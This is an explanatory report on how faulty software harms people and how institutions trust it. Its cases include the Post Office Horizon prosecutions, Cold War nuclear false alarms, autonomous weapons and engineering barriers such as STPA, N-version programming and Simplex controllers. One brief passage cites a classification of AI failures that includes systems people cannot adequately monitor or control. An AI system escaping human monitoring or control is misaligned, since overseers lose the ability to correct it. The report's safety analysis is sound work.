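The British Post Office is the best documented example of an institution that kept trusting faulty software while it harmed the people who used it every day. The software, an accounting system called Horizon, harmed them through the courts rather than by controlling dangerous machinery.

Subpostmasters run local post office branches, usually as independent businesses. Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu, kept their accounts and sometimes showed money missing. The Post Office prosecuted many of them for theft and fraud based on those figures. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. Most of those 90 also came after Horizon was first used in 1996.

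That is about 56 convictions a year, compared with about 8 before. A sevenfold rise after a change of software was a reason to investigate the software, although managers could have thought the new system was exposing thefts that paper accounts had hidden. Prosecution made the need to investigate harder to see, because each conviction seemed to confirm that Horizon's records were correct.

Some subpostmasters went to prison, and others paid fines or lost property, according to *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bentham's Gaze). In December 2019, High Court judge Mr Justice Fraser concluded that software errors could have caused the shortfalls in their accounts. Parliament quashed the convictions by law in May 2024.

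In *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, Thimbleby describes the scandal as a collision between an unreliable system and "management in denial". He suggests that people were slow to question the system because computers are so impressive that it seems natural to assume they are reliable. Managers then rely on that impression instead of a measured error rate.

### The law's presumption that computers work

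English law made it harder to challenge Horizon. Until 2000, prosecutors who wanted to use a computer-generated document had to prove that the computer had been working correctly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts in England and Wales have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports that the Post Office argued for this change in 1999, then used it to prosecute subpostmasters without having to show that Horizon worked.

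Almost every case now involves evidence from a phone or a computer, and the presumption avoids the delay of proving that each device worked. Defendants can still challenge it. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* explains that the threshold for doing so is low in principle, and that a successful challenge puts the burden of proof back on the prosecution.

In practice, a subpostmaster needed evidence of a fault in a system that only the Post Office and Fujitsu could examine. An operator could face the same problem after an industrial accident if the machine's records appeared to show human error. Such records can be wrong, as they were when the Therac-25 recorded a tiny dose after delivering a massive one.

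The government asked for evidence on changing the presumption that a computer is right in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). But according to Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025), the ministry cautioned that new rules would not stop an organisation from deliberately withholding evidence, as happened in the Post Office cases.

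The presumption was still in force in March 2026. *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing from the law reform charity JUSTICE, had supported an amendment to set conditions for admitting computer evidence. In the House of Lords on 10 March, Lord Beamish complained that the government's consultation had ended up in the "too hard to deal with" category (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Peers were expecting a change to the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases, but one complained that this would leave the presumption in place. The bill became law on 8 May (UK Parliament, 2026).

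The presumption suits trained components even less than it suits accounting software. A facial recognition system can work exactly as its developers intended and still identify the wrong person, because they expect some wrong matches. Probable Futures, a research project on AI in law enforcement, wants prosecutors to treat error rates as evidence that may help the defence. It also wants to require developers and prosecutors to prove that the systems are reliable.

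The Post Office is still contesting appeals against convictions involving older software, including Capture, an accounting program that some branches used before Horizon. Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals* reports that the Post Office's chairman, Nigel Railton, told MPs in January 2026 that legislation should overturn these convictions. He argues that until it does, the Post Office has legal duties as the original prosecutor. Lord Arbuthnot, who advises on compensation for Horizon's victims, was not convinced.

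### What the largest companies disclose

Outsiders can rarely see how a company decides to approve AI, but they can read what it publishes. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, including all of the top 100. They used a language model to find and classify statements about 24 AI risks, and people checked every classification.

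Only 6 of the top 100 companies acknowledged a risk of overreliance or unsafe use, as did an estimated 1.5% of the top 1,000 (plausible range 0.6% to 5.5%). More companies, 18% of the top 100 and an estimated 3.6% of the top 1,000, acknowledged that AI might not perform reliably. Meanwhile, AI use among American companies with at least 250 employees rose from 33% to 42% between January and August 2026, according to US Census Bureau figures quoted in the study.

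Among the top 100 companies, those most likely to run hazardous machinery disclosed few risks. Companies in the group covering agriculture, mining, construction and most manufacturing acknowledged an average of 0.6 of the 24 risks, compared with 7.1 in the information sector. Information companies may have more to disclose because many develop AI, but a mining company that uses AI to control trucks or crushers can cause injuries that a software publisher cannot.

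These figures do not measure how managers behave, because a company can control a risk without writing about it, or write about it and do nothing. The study also defines overreliance in terms of the people who use AI, so the definition would not cover a board that approved a system too readily. Of the top 100 companies, 71 reported some measure against AI risks, but Saeri and colleagues could seldom tell which risk a measure addressed, and an investor or regulator would have the same difficulty.

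### The case for delegating, and for accepting the machine

Managers have to approve things they do not fully understand. A hospital director cannot check the design of every scanner, and no single engineer understands every part of an airliner. Requiring managers to examine everything themselves would stop them from buying useful equipment without improving their judgement.

Engineers can be too confident as well, so a manager who trusts them can still be wrong. The shuttle's main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in some 250,000 seconds of running, equivalent to 500 missions for a single engine. Most of those failures came early, and engineers had apparently solved many of the problems. Even so, Feynman thought that surprises alone could give each engine a 1 in 500 chance of failing on a mission. The estimate from engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, was 1 in 10,000, which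 looks far too optimistic by comparison.

Refusing a good system can also lead to deaths. In a 2015 paper, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described algorithm aversion, a tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Participants in their experiments chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose the model, even if they had also seen it outperform the person. Participants forgave human errors more easily than the model's.

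A manager could make the same mistake with a machine. Suppose manual control of a process causes one serious accident in every 1,000 batches, and software causes one in every 2,000. A manager who removes the software after its first accident will probably have more accidents than one who keeps it.

This argument depends on knowing both accident rates. The researchers knew how accurate the model in their experiments was, but nobody knows how accurate immature software is, so caution about it isn't algorithm aversion. It makes sense to test the software where its mistakes can do no harm, then use it if it proves better. Dietvorst and his colleagues later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. Allowing adjustments may help a good system win acceptance, but a manager should be wary of doing so with a dangerous one, because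 it may make people more comfortable without making them safer.

### What a non-technical manager can be expected to know

A manager should know the worst thing the machine can do, how to put it in a safe state, and what will protect people if the software is wrong. The manager should also know whether a failure rate comes from measurements or from someone's judgement, who produced it, and whether it was obtained under conditions like those in the plant. Managers can learn this without a technical education, reading code, or understanding a neural network's weights, though they may need a technical adviser who does not work for the supplier.

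A manager can learn a lot about software without examining the code by asking who tests it and what happens when they find a mistake. The shuttle's flight software, which had more than 250,000 lines, is a good example. After the developers had tested it, a separate group tested it again as a suspicious customer would. This group had found only about six errors, and staff treated each one as very serious and studied how it had arisen. Feynman judged the system of checking to be of the highest quality.

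Yet managers had recently suggested cutting back those tests because they were expensive and seemed unnecessary so late in the programme. Feynman objected that even a small change in one part of the program could cause an error in another. If NASA wanted to save money, he wrote, it should make fewer changes and test each one just as thoroughly.

Managers can also look for disagreement about risk. Feynman was not a shuttle engineer, but he saw that something was wrong when the engineers estimated a much higher risk than their managers did. A manager can make the same comparison by asking engineers for their own written estimates before anyone summarises them.

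## How one defect could cause harm on a large scale

A manager who approves faulty software for one machine endangers the people near it. The same defect can do far more damage if many machines run that software, if links between systems let one failure trigger others, or if a single action by the machine can be catastrophic.

Identical software can cause failures to happen all at once. Suppose a company has 100,000 vehicles, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing its brakes on any given day:

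- If worn parts cause the failures, about one vehicle fails each day.
- If a shared software defect causes them, all 100,000 vehicles could fail on the same day, about once in 274 years.

Both cases average one failure a day, but hospitals could cope with only the first. Engineers call the second a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent parts fail for the same reason. Ariane 5 lost both its inertial reference units this way.

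Connections between machines can spread a failure to equipment that has no defect. In August 2003, a software error disabled the alarms in an Ohio power company's control room. Operators did not realise that power lines were failing, and the failures spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power.

A nuclear launch is the clearest example of a single catastrophic action. Nuclear warning systems also link many sensors, computers and command posts, so their false alarms are useful evidence of how a small defect can spread. None of the alarms described here led to a launch, so they can show how an error starts and what stops it, but not how often an error might cause a launch.

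### How the American warning system worked

American satellites detected the heat of missile launches, and ground radars tracked objects in flight. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command in Colorado, analysed the data and sent its results to three other command posts. One belonged to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. The others were at the Pentagon and a backup site in Maryland. All three also received some satellite and radar data directly, so their officers could compare it with NORAD's analysis.

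Officers evaluated possible attacks in conference calls. A missile display conference connected the duty officers, and a threat assessment conference brought in more senior commanders. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that a missile attack conference would have included the President, but that nobody had ever called one. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America. Only four alarms in that period led to a threat assessment conference.

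### Exercise data on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Early press reports blamed a staff member for loading the wrong tape. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live displays.

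In *NORAD False Alarm*, White House aide William Odom (1979) forwarded an account that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles from submarines, while working radars detected none. Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately recognise the attack as false, but officers at SAC and the Pentagon saw within a minute that it did not match the sensor data. Officers judged the alarm false in less than six minutes.

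NORAD still sent up ten fighters, and the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war took off without Carter. Accounts differ on how the nuclear forces reacted. Brown told Carter that none of them went on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. According to the headline of a later National Security Archive posting, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the warning appeared that an attack was under way, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes. Brown wrote soon after the event and had access to secret records, but he had reason to reassure the President.

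The story of a telephone call that night is also doubtful. Former defense secretary Robert Gates wrote in a memoir that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute from calling the President when he learned that the alarm was false. Odom's notes, published in 2020, give reason to doubt that this happened in 1979, and Brzezinski may have confused two alarms.

Investigators never established exactly how the test data reached the screens. After four months of work, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that they could not reproduce the failure and that human error, computer error or both could have caused it. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the alarm but was refused for lack of funds. Afterward, the government spent $16 million on a separate test facility, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

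### A faulty chip, June 1980

The next false alarms probably came from a 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. Investigators concluded that the chip had failed and was replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random, so the other command posts saw missiles on their screens. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed nothing wrong. NORAD also had no way of seeing what it was sending.

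The faulty chip was a hardware failure, but the message format was a requirements error because it allowed one wrong digit to look like an attack. GAO also blamed insufficient software checks on outgoing messages.

Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, compared the surviving accounts in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). His reconstruction of the alarm on 3 June gives approximately this sequence:

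| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 missiles, then 200 after 18 seconds |
| 2 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 24 | The same officer raises it to a threat assessment conference |
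| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

Shortly after the first conference began, a screen showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed. Hart and Goldwater found that officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different numbers.

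The alert nevertheless continued for half an hour. Hart and Goldwater thought the duty officer had called the more serious conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig considers this too generous, because a conference at that level sets off further military preparations. He argues that the officers relied too heavily on their checklists, which had no option for reporting that they distrusted the display.

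On 6 June, NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warnings returned. A program change meant to catch the error did not work, and SAC crews started their engines again. Hart and Goldwater defended starting the engines as a sensible precaution that did not authorise an attack. Podvig agrees that it was reversible, but questions why SAC repeated it when everyone knew the system was producing false warnings.

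These alarms left much better evidence than the one in 1979. Brown described them to Carter within days in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), and both the senators and GAO investigated. But the accounts disagree about some times, and GAO lists a threat assessment conference on 6 June that Podvig thinks never happened. The faulty chip is the likely cause, but this has not been proven. NORAD could not make the chip fail again in later tests, and random 2s do not explain why one screen briefly showed 9,000 missiles on 28 May.

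### Sunlight mistaken for missiles, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then several more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the bunker where officers checked such warnings.

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) identifies sunlight as the likely cause. The satellite viewed American missile fields at a shallow angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the background light. That night, the sun, the satellite and a missile field in Montana were in line, and high clouds could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors. Forden and colleagues call this a guess, but it fits the geometry, and the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite the following year to watch the same fields from a different angle.

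Petrov had learned to expect an American attack with hundreds of missiles, but the system reported five. He also had no confirmation from radar or a telescope (Korducki, 2025, *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*). He reported the warning as a false alarm, even though the system had rated it as highly reliable. Petrov believed that investigators later tried to make him a scapegoat instead of admitting that the equipment had gone into service too soon.

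His decision may not have been the only thing that prevented a war. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) explains that Soviet leaders would first have issued a preliminary command, which made it possible to send a launch order. They would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. Chatham House suggests that the alarm could have led to a preliminary command, which is compatible with Podvig's view, quoted by Korducki, that "nobody would've launched anything based on that information."

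The evidence about the Soviet alarm is much weaker than the evidence about the American ones. Podvig describes documentary evidence of Soviet nuclear accidents as "virtually nonexistent", so historians rely mainly on interviews, memoirs and semi-official histories. Petrov's own account makes his reasons fairly clear, but any claim about what his superiors would have done is an inference from Soviet procedures.

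*AI Accidents: An Emerging Threat* (2021), by Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner, divides AI failures into three types that also help explain these older alarms. In a failure of robustness, unusual inputs cause a system to malfunction, as sunlight apparently did in 1983. In a failure of specification, the system pursues something slightly different from what its designers wanted. In a failure of assurance, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system, as when NORAD could not see its own outgoing messages.

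### What the larger scenarios assume

All four of these hypothetical cases start from failures that have already happened, but they need different amounts of further bad luck or bad design:

| Scenario | What has already happened | What must also be true |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty update to a fleet of vehicles | One update has disabled millions of computers | Tests miss the fault, and it makes vehicles dangerous |
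| Wrong command to armed robots | Software faults have caused accidents with uncrewed boats | Many weapons can fire without approval, and nobody can stop them quickly |
| Opposing automated forces | Trading programs have reacted to one another and worsened a market crash | Both sides let software attack, and each response makes the next one stronger |
| Automated advice in a nuclear crisis | False warnings have reached military commanders | Leaders rely on the advice without independent evidence |

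The vehicle scenario could happen with technology already in use. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. A similar mistake in a fleet of cars might leave them all parked, which would be disruptive but rarely dangerous. The harm would be much greater if the cars stopped on motorways or no longer recognised pedestrians.

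Companies can reduce the danger by giving an update to a few vehicles first. Suppose 1,000 cars out of 100,000 test an update for a week, and a defect causes one dangerous incident in every 10,000 days of driving by a single car:

- Total test driving: 1,000 cars × 7 days = 7,000 car-days
- Chance of at least one incident during the test: about 50%
- Expected incidents after full release: 10 a day

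A week-long test could also miss a defect that appears only in freezing weather, and the defect might then affect thousands of cars at once on the first freezing night.

### A wrong command to armed robots

Turchin and Denkenberger, whose classification covers risks to civilisation, include a "wrong command to robotic army" as an example of human error. They note that the danger from an attack on machine control systems depends on the number of machines and how powerful each one is. The same is true of an accident. A thousand drones with one small explosive each could cause a massacre but not end civilisation. Ending civilisation would require far more weapons, or more powerful ones, and a failure that continued across much of the world. Turchin and Denkenberger leave the relative probability of such scenarios for future work.

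Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, examines how much damage a weapon could do before people regained control. An operator who approves each attack may be able to stop after the first mistake. An autonomous weapon might keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and others with the same software might do the same. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show that an operator's approval is not enough if the operator has no independent information.

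Smaller failures have occurred in recent tests. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat stalled during a US Navy test off California, and a second boat hit its side and vaulted over its deck. In an earlier accident, an autonomous boat being towed suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. These reports show that uncrewed vessels can fail in basic ways, but not that many armed vessels would fail together.

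In February 2026, a dispute over whether language models are reliable enough for such weapons became public. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused to let the US Defense Department use them in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the most advanced models were "simply not reliable enough", though he accepted that autonomous weapons might eventually be important for national defence. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want to use AI to develop weapons that operated without human involvement, but must be free to use the models for all lawful purposes.

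The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about who should set the limits. Amodei's warning deserves some weight because suppliers rarely turn down business by calling their own products unreliable. But neither statement included a measured failure rate for a weapon, so a commander would still need evidence from tests of the complete system.

### Opposing forces that react to each other

Automated forces could also escalate a conflict by responding to each other faster than people could intervene. Scharre compares this danger to the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, but no equivalent authority can pause opposing armies.

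The rules for responding may matter more than the size of the first mistake. If each response is 20% stronger than the one before, the tenth is about 6.2 times as strong as the original action (1.2¹⁰). If each is 20% weaker, the tenth is about 11% as strong. For fast software to escalate a war, both sides must also let their systems attack without approval, and the responses must keep growing.

The 1980 alarms raised a similar concern, although people still made the decisions. Journalists asked American officials whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and respond with their own. According to the National Security Archive, one official replied, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

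### Automated advice in a nuclear crisis

In a 2023 article, Podvig imagines that the screen in 1980 had shown an AI's assessment of the situation instead of a set of numbers. Officers could still have called NORAD, but the call might not have settled the matter if NORAD did not know how the AI had reached its conclusion.

A convincing mistake could be harder to recognise than the random 2s of June 1980, when officers noticed that the numbers made no sense and differed between command posts. In November 1979, officers had to recognise a false attack that designers had created for an exercise. A language model could also turn bad data into a consistent explanation, and every command post might receive the same one. Officers would then depend even more on direct access to the satellite and radar data.

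This mistake could cause a nuclear war only if leaders also ordered a launch based on the false assessment before anyone corrected it. Soviet procedures made that unlikely in 1983. Russia's published doctrine has since listed reliable data about an incoming missile attack among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. Podvig (2025) thinks that this condition allows Russia to launch before any explosions, but that it does not prove Russia would prefer to do so.

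### Whether such accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in some systems, however carefully people run them. In these systems, the parts interact in ways nobody expects, and one failure leads to another too quickly for people to stop it. Extra safety devices can worsen the problem by making the system more complex. For example, NORAD's line-checking messages, which were meant to detect communication failures, turned a faulty chip into a warning of nuclear attack.

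Researchers including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts questioned this pessimism. They studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which do dangerous work with few serious accidents. They attributed these safety records to constant training, overlapping checks and a willingness to let the people closest to a problem act on it. The US Navy has not lost a submarine certified under the safety programme it created after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963.

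The false alarms support parts of both theories. Independent sensors and experienced officers stopped the American alarms from escalating, as the research on reliable organisations would predict. But the political scientist Scott Sagan, who compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), considered the 1979 and 1980 alarms normal accidents. He criticised officials for blaming a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape instead of the organisation. He also thought the outcome could have been worse if a false alarm had coincided with a political crisis or a Soviet missile test.

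GAO's findings help separate bad management from unavoidable risk. GAO considered the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 preventable. But it expected that an unusual real event, such as the Soviet submarine exercise that set off an alarm in March 1980, could mislead the system again, because nobody can design for every exception. Perrow's argument is more convincing for such events than for a decision to run tests on a live warning system.

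An inevitable accident can also be very rare. If the chance of an accident is a constant 1% each year, the chance of one within 50 years is about 39%. If better management reduces the annual chance to 0.1%, the chance over 50 years falls to about 5%. That would be a great improvement for most machines, but it might still be unacceptable if one accident could start a nuclear war.

Long safe records are also harder to achieve when people cannot practise the most important decision. A carrier crew handles thousands of real landings and soon learns whether each one was done properly. The warning officers had almost seven routine display conferences a day, so they had plenty of experience with harmless signals but none with a real nuclear attack. After the alarms in June 1980, Brown worried that repeated false warnings might lead people to ignore a real one.

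## Engineering barriers between a software error and an injury

The false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 did no lasting harm partly because officers could check them against sensors that the errors had not affected. Engineers can build similar protection into ordinary machines, but they have to assume that the software will make mistakes and keep those mistakes from injuring anyone. After studying the Therac-25, Leveson and Turner wrote of complex software that "there will always be another bug", and concluded that the whole system has to stay safe despite errors in its programs.

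### Finding the dangerous commands

A barrier helps only against a danger that somebody has thought of, so the design starts with a hazard analysis. Traditional methods look mainly for parts that could break, and can miss software that works as specified but gives a dangerous command. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, describe a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which covers both. It has four steps:

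1. List the losses to prevent, such as deaths, and the hazards that could lead to them. Reverse each hazard to get a constraint, a condition that the system has to meet.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives each command and what information comes back.
3. Find the circumstances in which each command would lead to a hazard. The handbook calls these unsafe control actions.
4. Work out how each one could happen, for example through a false sensor reading or a missing requirement.

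For the heated pressure vessel, the loss is an injury to workers and the hazard is a pressure above the vessel's limit. The control structure is the loop of operator, controller, valves and sensors. A command can be unsafe in four ways, and each one gives the engineers a more specific constraint:

| How the command is unsafe | Example | Constraint on the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | It does not open the vent when the pressure passes its target | Open the vent whenever the pressure passes its target |
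| Given when dangerous | It supplies steam above the target pressure with the vent shut | Above the target, supply steam only if a sensor confirms that the vent is open |
| Too early, too late or out of order | It starts cooling after the sugar is producing heat faster than the water can remove it | Start cooling before the sugar reaches a set temperature |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | It stops cooling while the sugar is still producing heat | Keep cooling until the temperature has stayed low for a set time |

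The constraint on steam requires a sensor that reads the vent valve's position, and Reactor 6 did not have one. An analyst could have found that gap on paper before anyone heated a batch. But the constraints on cooling depend on chemistry that the managers in Louisville did not know, and STPA could not have supplied that knowledge.

Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* applies STPA to a similar reactor and compares it with older methods. An earlier study of component failures in a blood gas analyser had found 75 causes of accidents, and a student using STPA found 175 with less effort. In a blind comparison by the Electric Power Research Institute, only STPA found the scenario behind a real accident. Thomas helped develop STPA, and a longer list of causes does not by itself make a machine safer. The results still support using STPA where software gives the commands, because a search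 for broken parts misses the most causes there.

### Barriers outside the program

Once engineers have the constraints, they must decide what will enforce them. If the only protection is in the program that controls the machine, one error can both cause the danger and disable the protection.

The most reliable barrier is to remove or reduce the hazard. A software error cannot overheat a tank if its heater is too weak to bring it to a dangerous temperature. Halving the speed of a 200-kilogram robot from 2 metres per second to 1 cuts its kinetic energy from 400 joules to 100, because kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed. The robot will also do less work per hour, so managers may need to be persuaded to accept the lower speed.

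The Therac-25 lacked the hardware interlocks that had made the same coding error harmless in the Therac-20. But an interlock can also cause an accident if its conditions are wrong. Aircraft software stops pilots from using the thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft after landing, until it detects that the wheels are on the ground. Leveson and Thomas describe a landing on a very wet runway where the wheels slid over the water without spinning normally. The software kept the reversers locked, and the aircraft ran off the end. In Moscow in 2012, the reversers on a Tupolev airliner also stayed locked after a soft touchdown in a crosswind. The pilots increased engine power, expecting the reversers to slow the aircraft, and drove it forward into an embankment.

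Engineers can also limit what the software may command. MCAS lacked an adequate limit on how far its repeated commands could move the tail. Limits are useful even when a person gives the commands. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient's judgement, so the pump has to be safe however often the patient presses the button.

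A safety limit on a machine's actions has to match the hazard. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) studies a robot that could cause a short circuit by laying a metal object across two battery terminals. A trained component controls the robot's movements. The researchers leave it unchanged and add a separate filter that can block its commands. They test whether a rule against contact with two terminals at once gives a better balance of safety and useful work. A rule against approaching any terminal would also prevent the short circuit, but it could stop the robot from taking the battery apart.

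An independent shutdown system has its own sensor, logic and means of stopping the machine. On the vessel, a separate pressure switch could close a second steam valve without involving the main controller. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes checking which barriers against each of a robot's hazards would still work if the trained component failed. It also recommends measuring how long the robot takes to reach a safe state after a stop command, because a stop that takes two seconds will not protect a hand that the robot would reach in one.

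A watchdog timer protects against a program that freezes or becomes too slow. The program has to send a signal at regular intervals, and if a signal is late, the watchdog puts the machine in a safe state or starts a backup. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar check on a neural network that balanced a pendulum. The controller worked in cycles of 4 milliseconds. In 10,000 samples, the slowest round trip through the network took 3.976 milliseconds, only 0.024 milliseconds short of the deadline. A watchdog cannot detect a wrong answer that arrives on time, and it would not have stopped the Therac-25, whose program kept running through the overdoses.

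Several sensors protect against a false reading, but engineers have to decide how many must agree before the machine stops. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of real dangers, gives a false alarm in 1% of normal batches, and fails independently of the others:

| Arrangement | Dangers missed | Batches stopped by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Two sensors, either of which can stop the machine | 0.01% | 1.99% |
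| Two sensors that must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three sensors, any two of which must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Three sensors are better than one in both respects. But burnt sugar could clog three identical gauges in the same batch, so engineers prefer sensors that work in different ways, such as a pressure gauge and a thermometer.

### When two barriers fail together

Standards rate a safety function by its probability of failure on demand, as *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* explains. A demand is an occasion on which the machine becomes dangerous and the barrier has to act. Suppose a machine has one dangerous demand a year and two barriers that each fail once in 100 demands:

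- If they fail independently: 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000, so harm is expected once in 10,000 years
- If 5% of the first barrier's failures also disable the second: 1/100 × (5% + 95% × 1/100) ≈ 1/1,700, or once in about 1,700 years

A small overlap makes harm almost six times as frequent. A company with 1,000 of these machines would expect one accident about every 20 months instead of one every ten years. The obvious improvements help surprisingly little:

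| Change to the design | Harm expected about once in |
|---|---|
| No change | 1,700 years |
| Make the second barrier ten times as reliable | 2,000 years |
| Add a third barrier that the shared cause also disables | 2,000 years |
| Reduce the overlap from 5% to 1% | 5,000 years |

The money is therefore better spent on finding what the barriers share, such as a power supply, a sensor or a technician who sets both wrongly. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft with a system for clearing smoke if a battery malfunctioned. When a battery did malfunction in 2013, the unit that powered the smoke system shut down too, and the smoke could not escape properly. The manufacturer had predicted that a battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

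These calculations are more trustworthy for valves and switches than for programs. Leveson argues that nobody can give a meaningful probability for a particular software flaw, because anyone who knew enough about the flaw to do so could fix it.

### Separate programs with the same mistakes

Engineers have tried to get independent software by asking several teams to write the same program. In this method, called N-version programming, the machine runs all the versions and uses the answer that most of them give. Its promised reliability depends on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

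Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After a program passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. In two of the tests, eight programs failed.

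Their counts also show how much a vote among three programs would have helped. The figures below are averages over every possible group of three:

- One program alone: wrong about 700 times in a million tests
- Three programs, if they had failed independently: at least two wrong about once in a million
- Three programs, as they actually failed: at least two wrong about 37 times in a million

Voting would have made failure about 19 times rarer. If the failures had been independent, it would have made failure more than 600 times rarer, so an engineer who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated the benefit of voting.

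About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in either of two orders. Programs from both universities shared faults, and so did the program by the most experienced real-time programmer. Different teams tend to make mistakes in the same difficult parts of a problem, and Knight and Leveson blamed the problem's difficulty rather than the specification for the shared faults.

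The experiment used one small problem, and no program was longer than 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it was useless. They advised against relying on it where lives were at stake until there was more evidence.

Two versions can still be useful if the machine has a safe state. Swedish railways ran two signalling programs side by side and turned the signals red whenever the programs disagreed. The Airbus A310's flap control also compared two programs and disconnected if their outputs differed too much, leaving the crew to use backup procedures. Comparing the programs catches any error they do not share.

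*Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, so people are experimenting with many versions again. Versions from one model could easily share its mistakes, so anyone using them should count how often they fail together. Adding versions also won't correct an incomplete specification.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

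Engineers can back up a complex program with one simple enough to verify, rather than with a second program just as complicated. Crenshaw (2008) traces this approach, called the Simplex architecture, to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. A complex controller normally runs the machine, a simple controller serves as a backup, and a monitor selects which one has control.

Sha illustrates the principle with two programs that sort a list, one fast but unproven and the other slow but proven correct. The computer lets the fast program try, checks whether the result is in order, and uses the slow program if the result is wrong or late. A machine is harder, because often nobody can check whether a command is the best one. The monitor can check something more limited, which is whether the simple controller could still recover afterwards:

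- If it could, the machine carries out the complex controller's command.
- If it might not, the monitor rejects the command and gives the simple controller control.
- The complex controller gets control back only when the machine is well inside the safe region.

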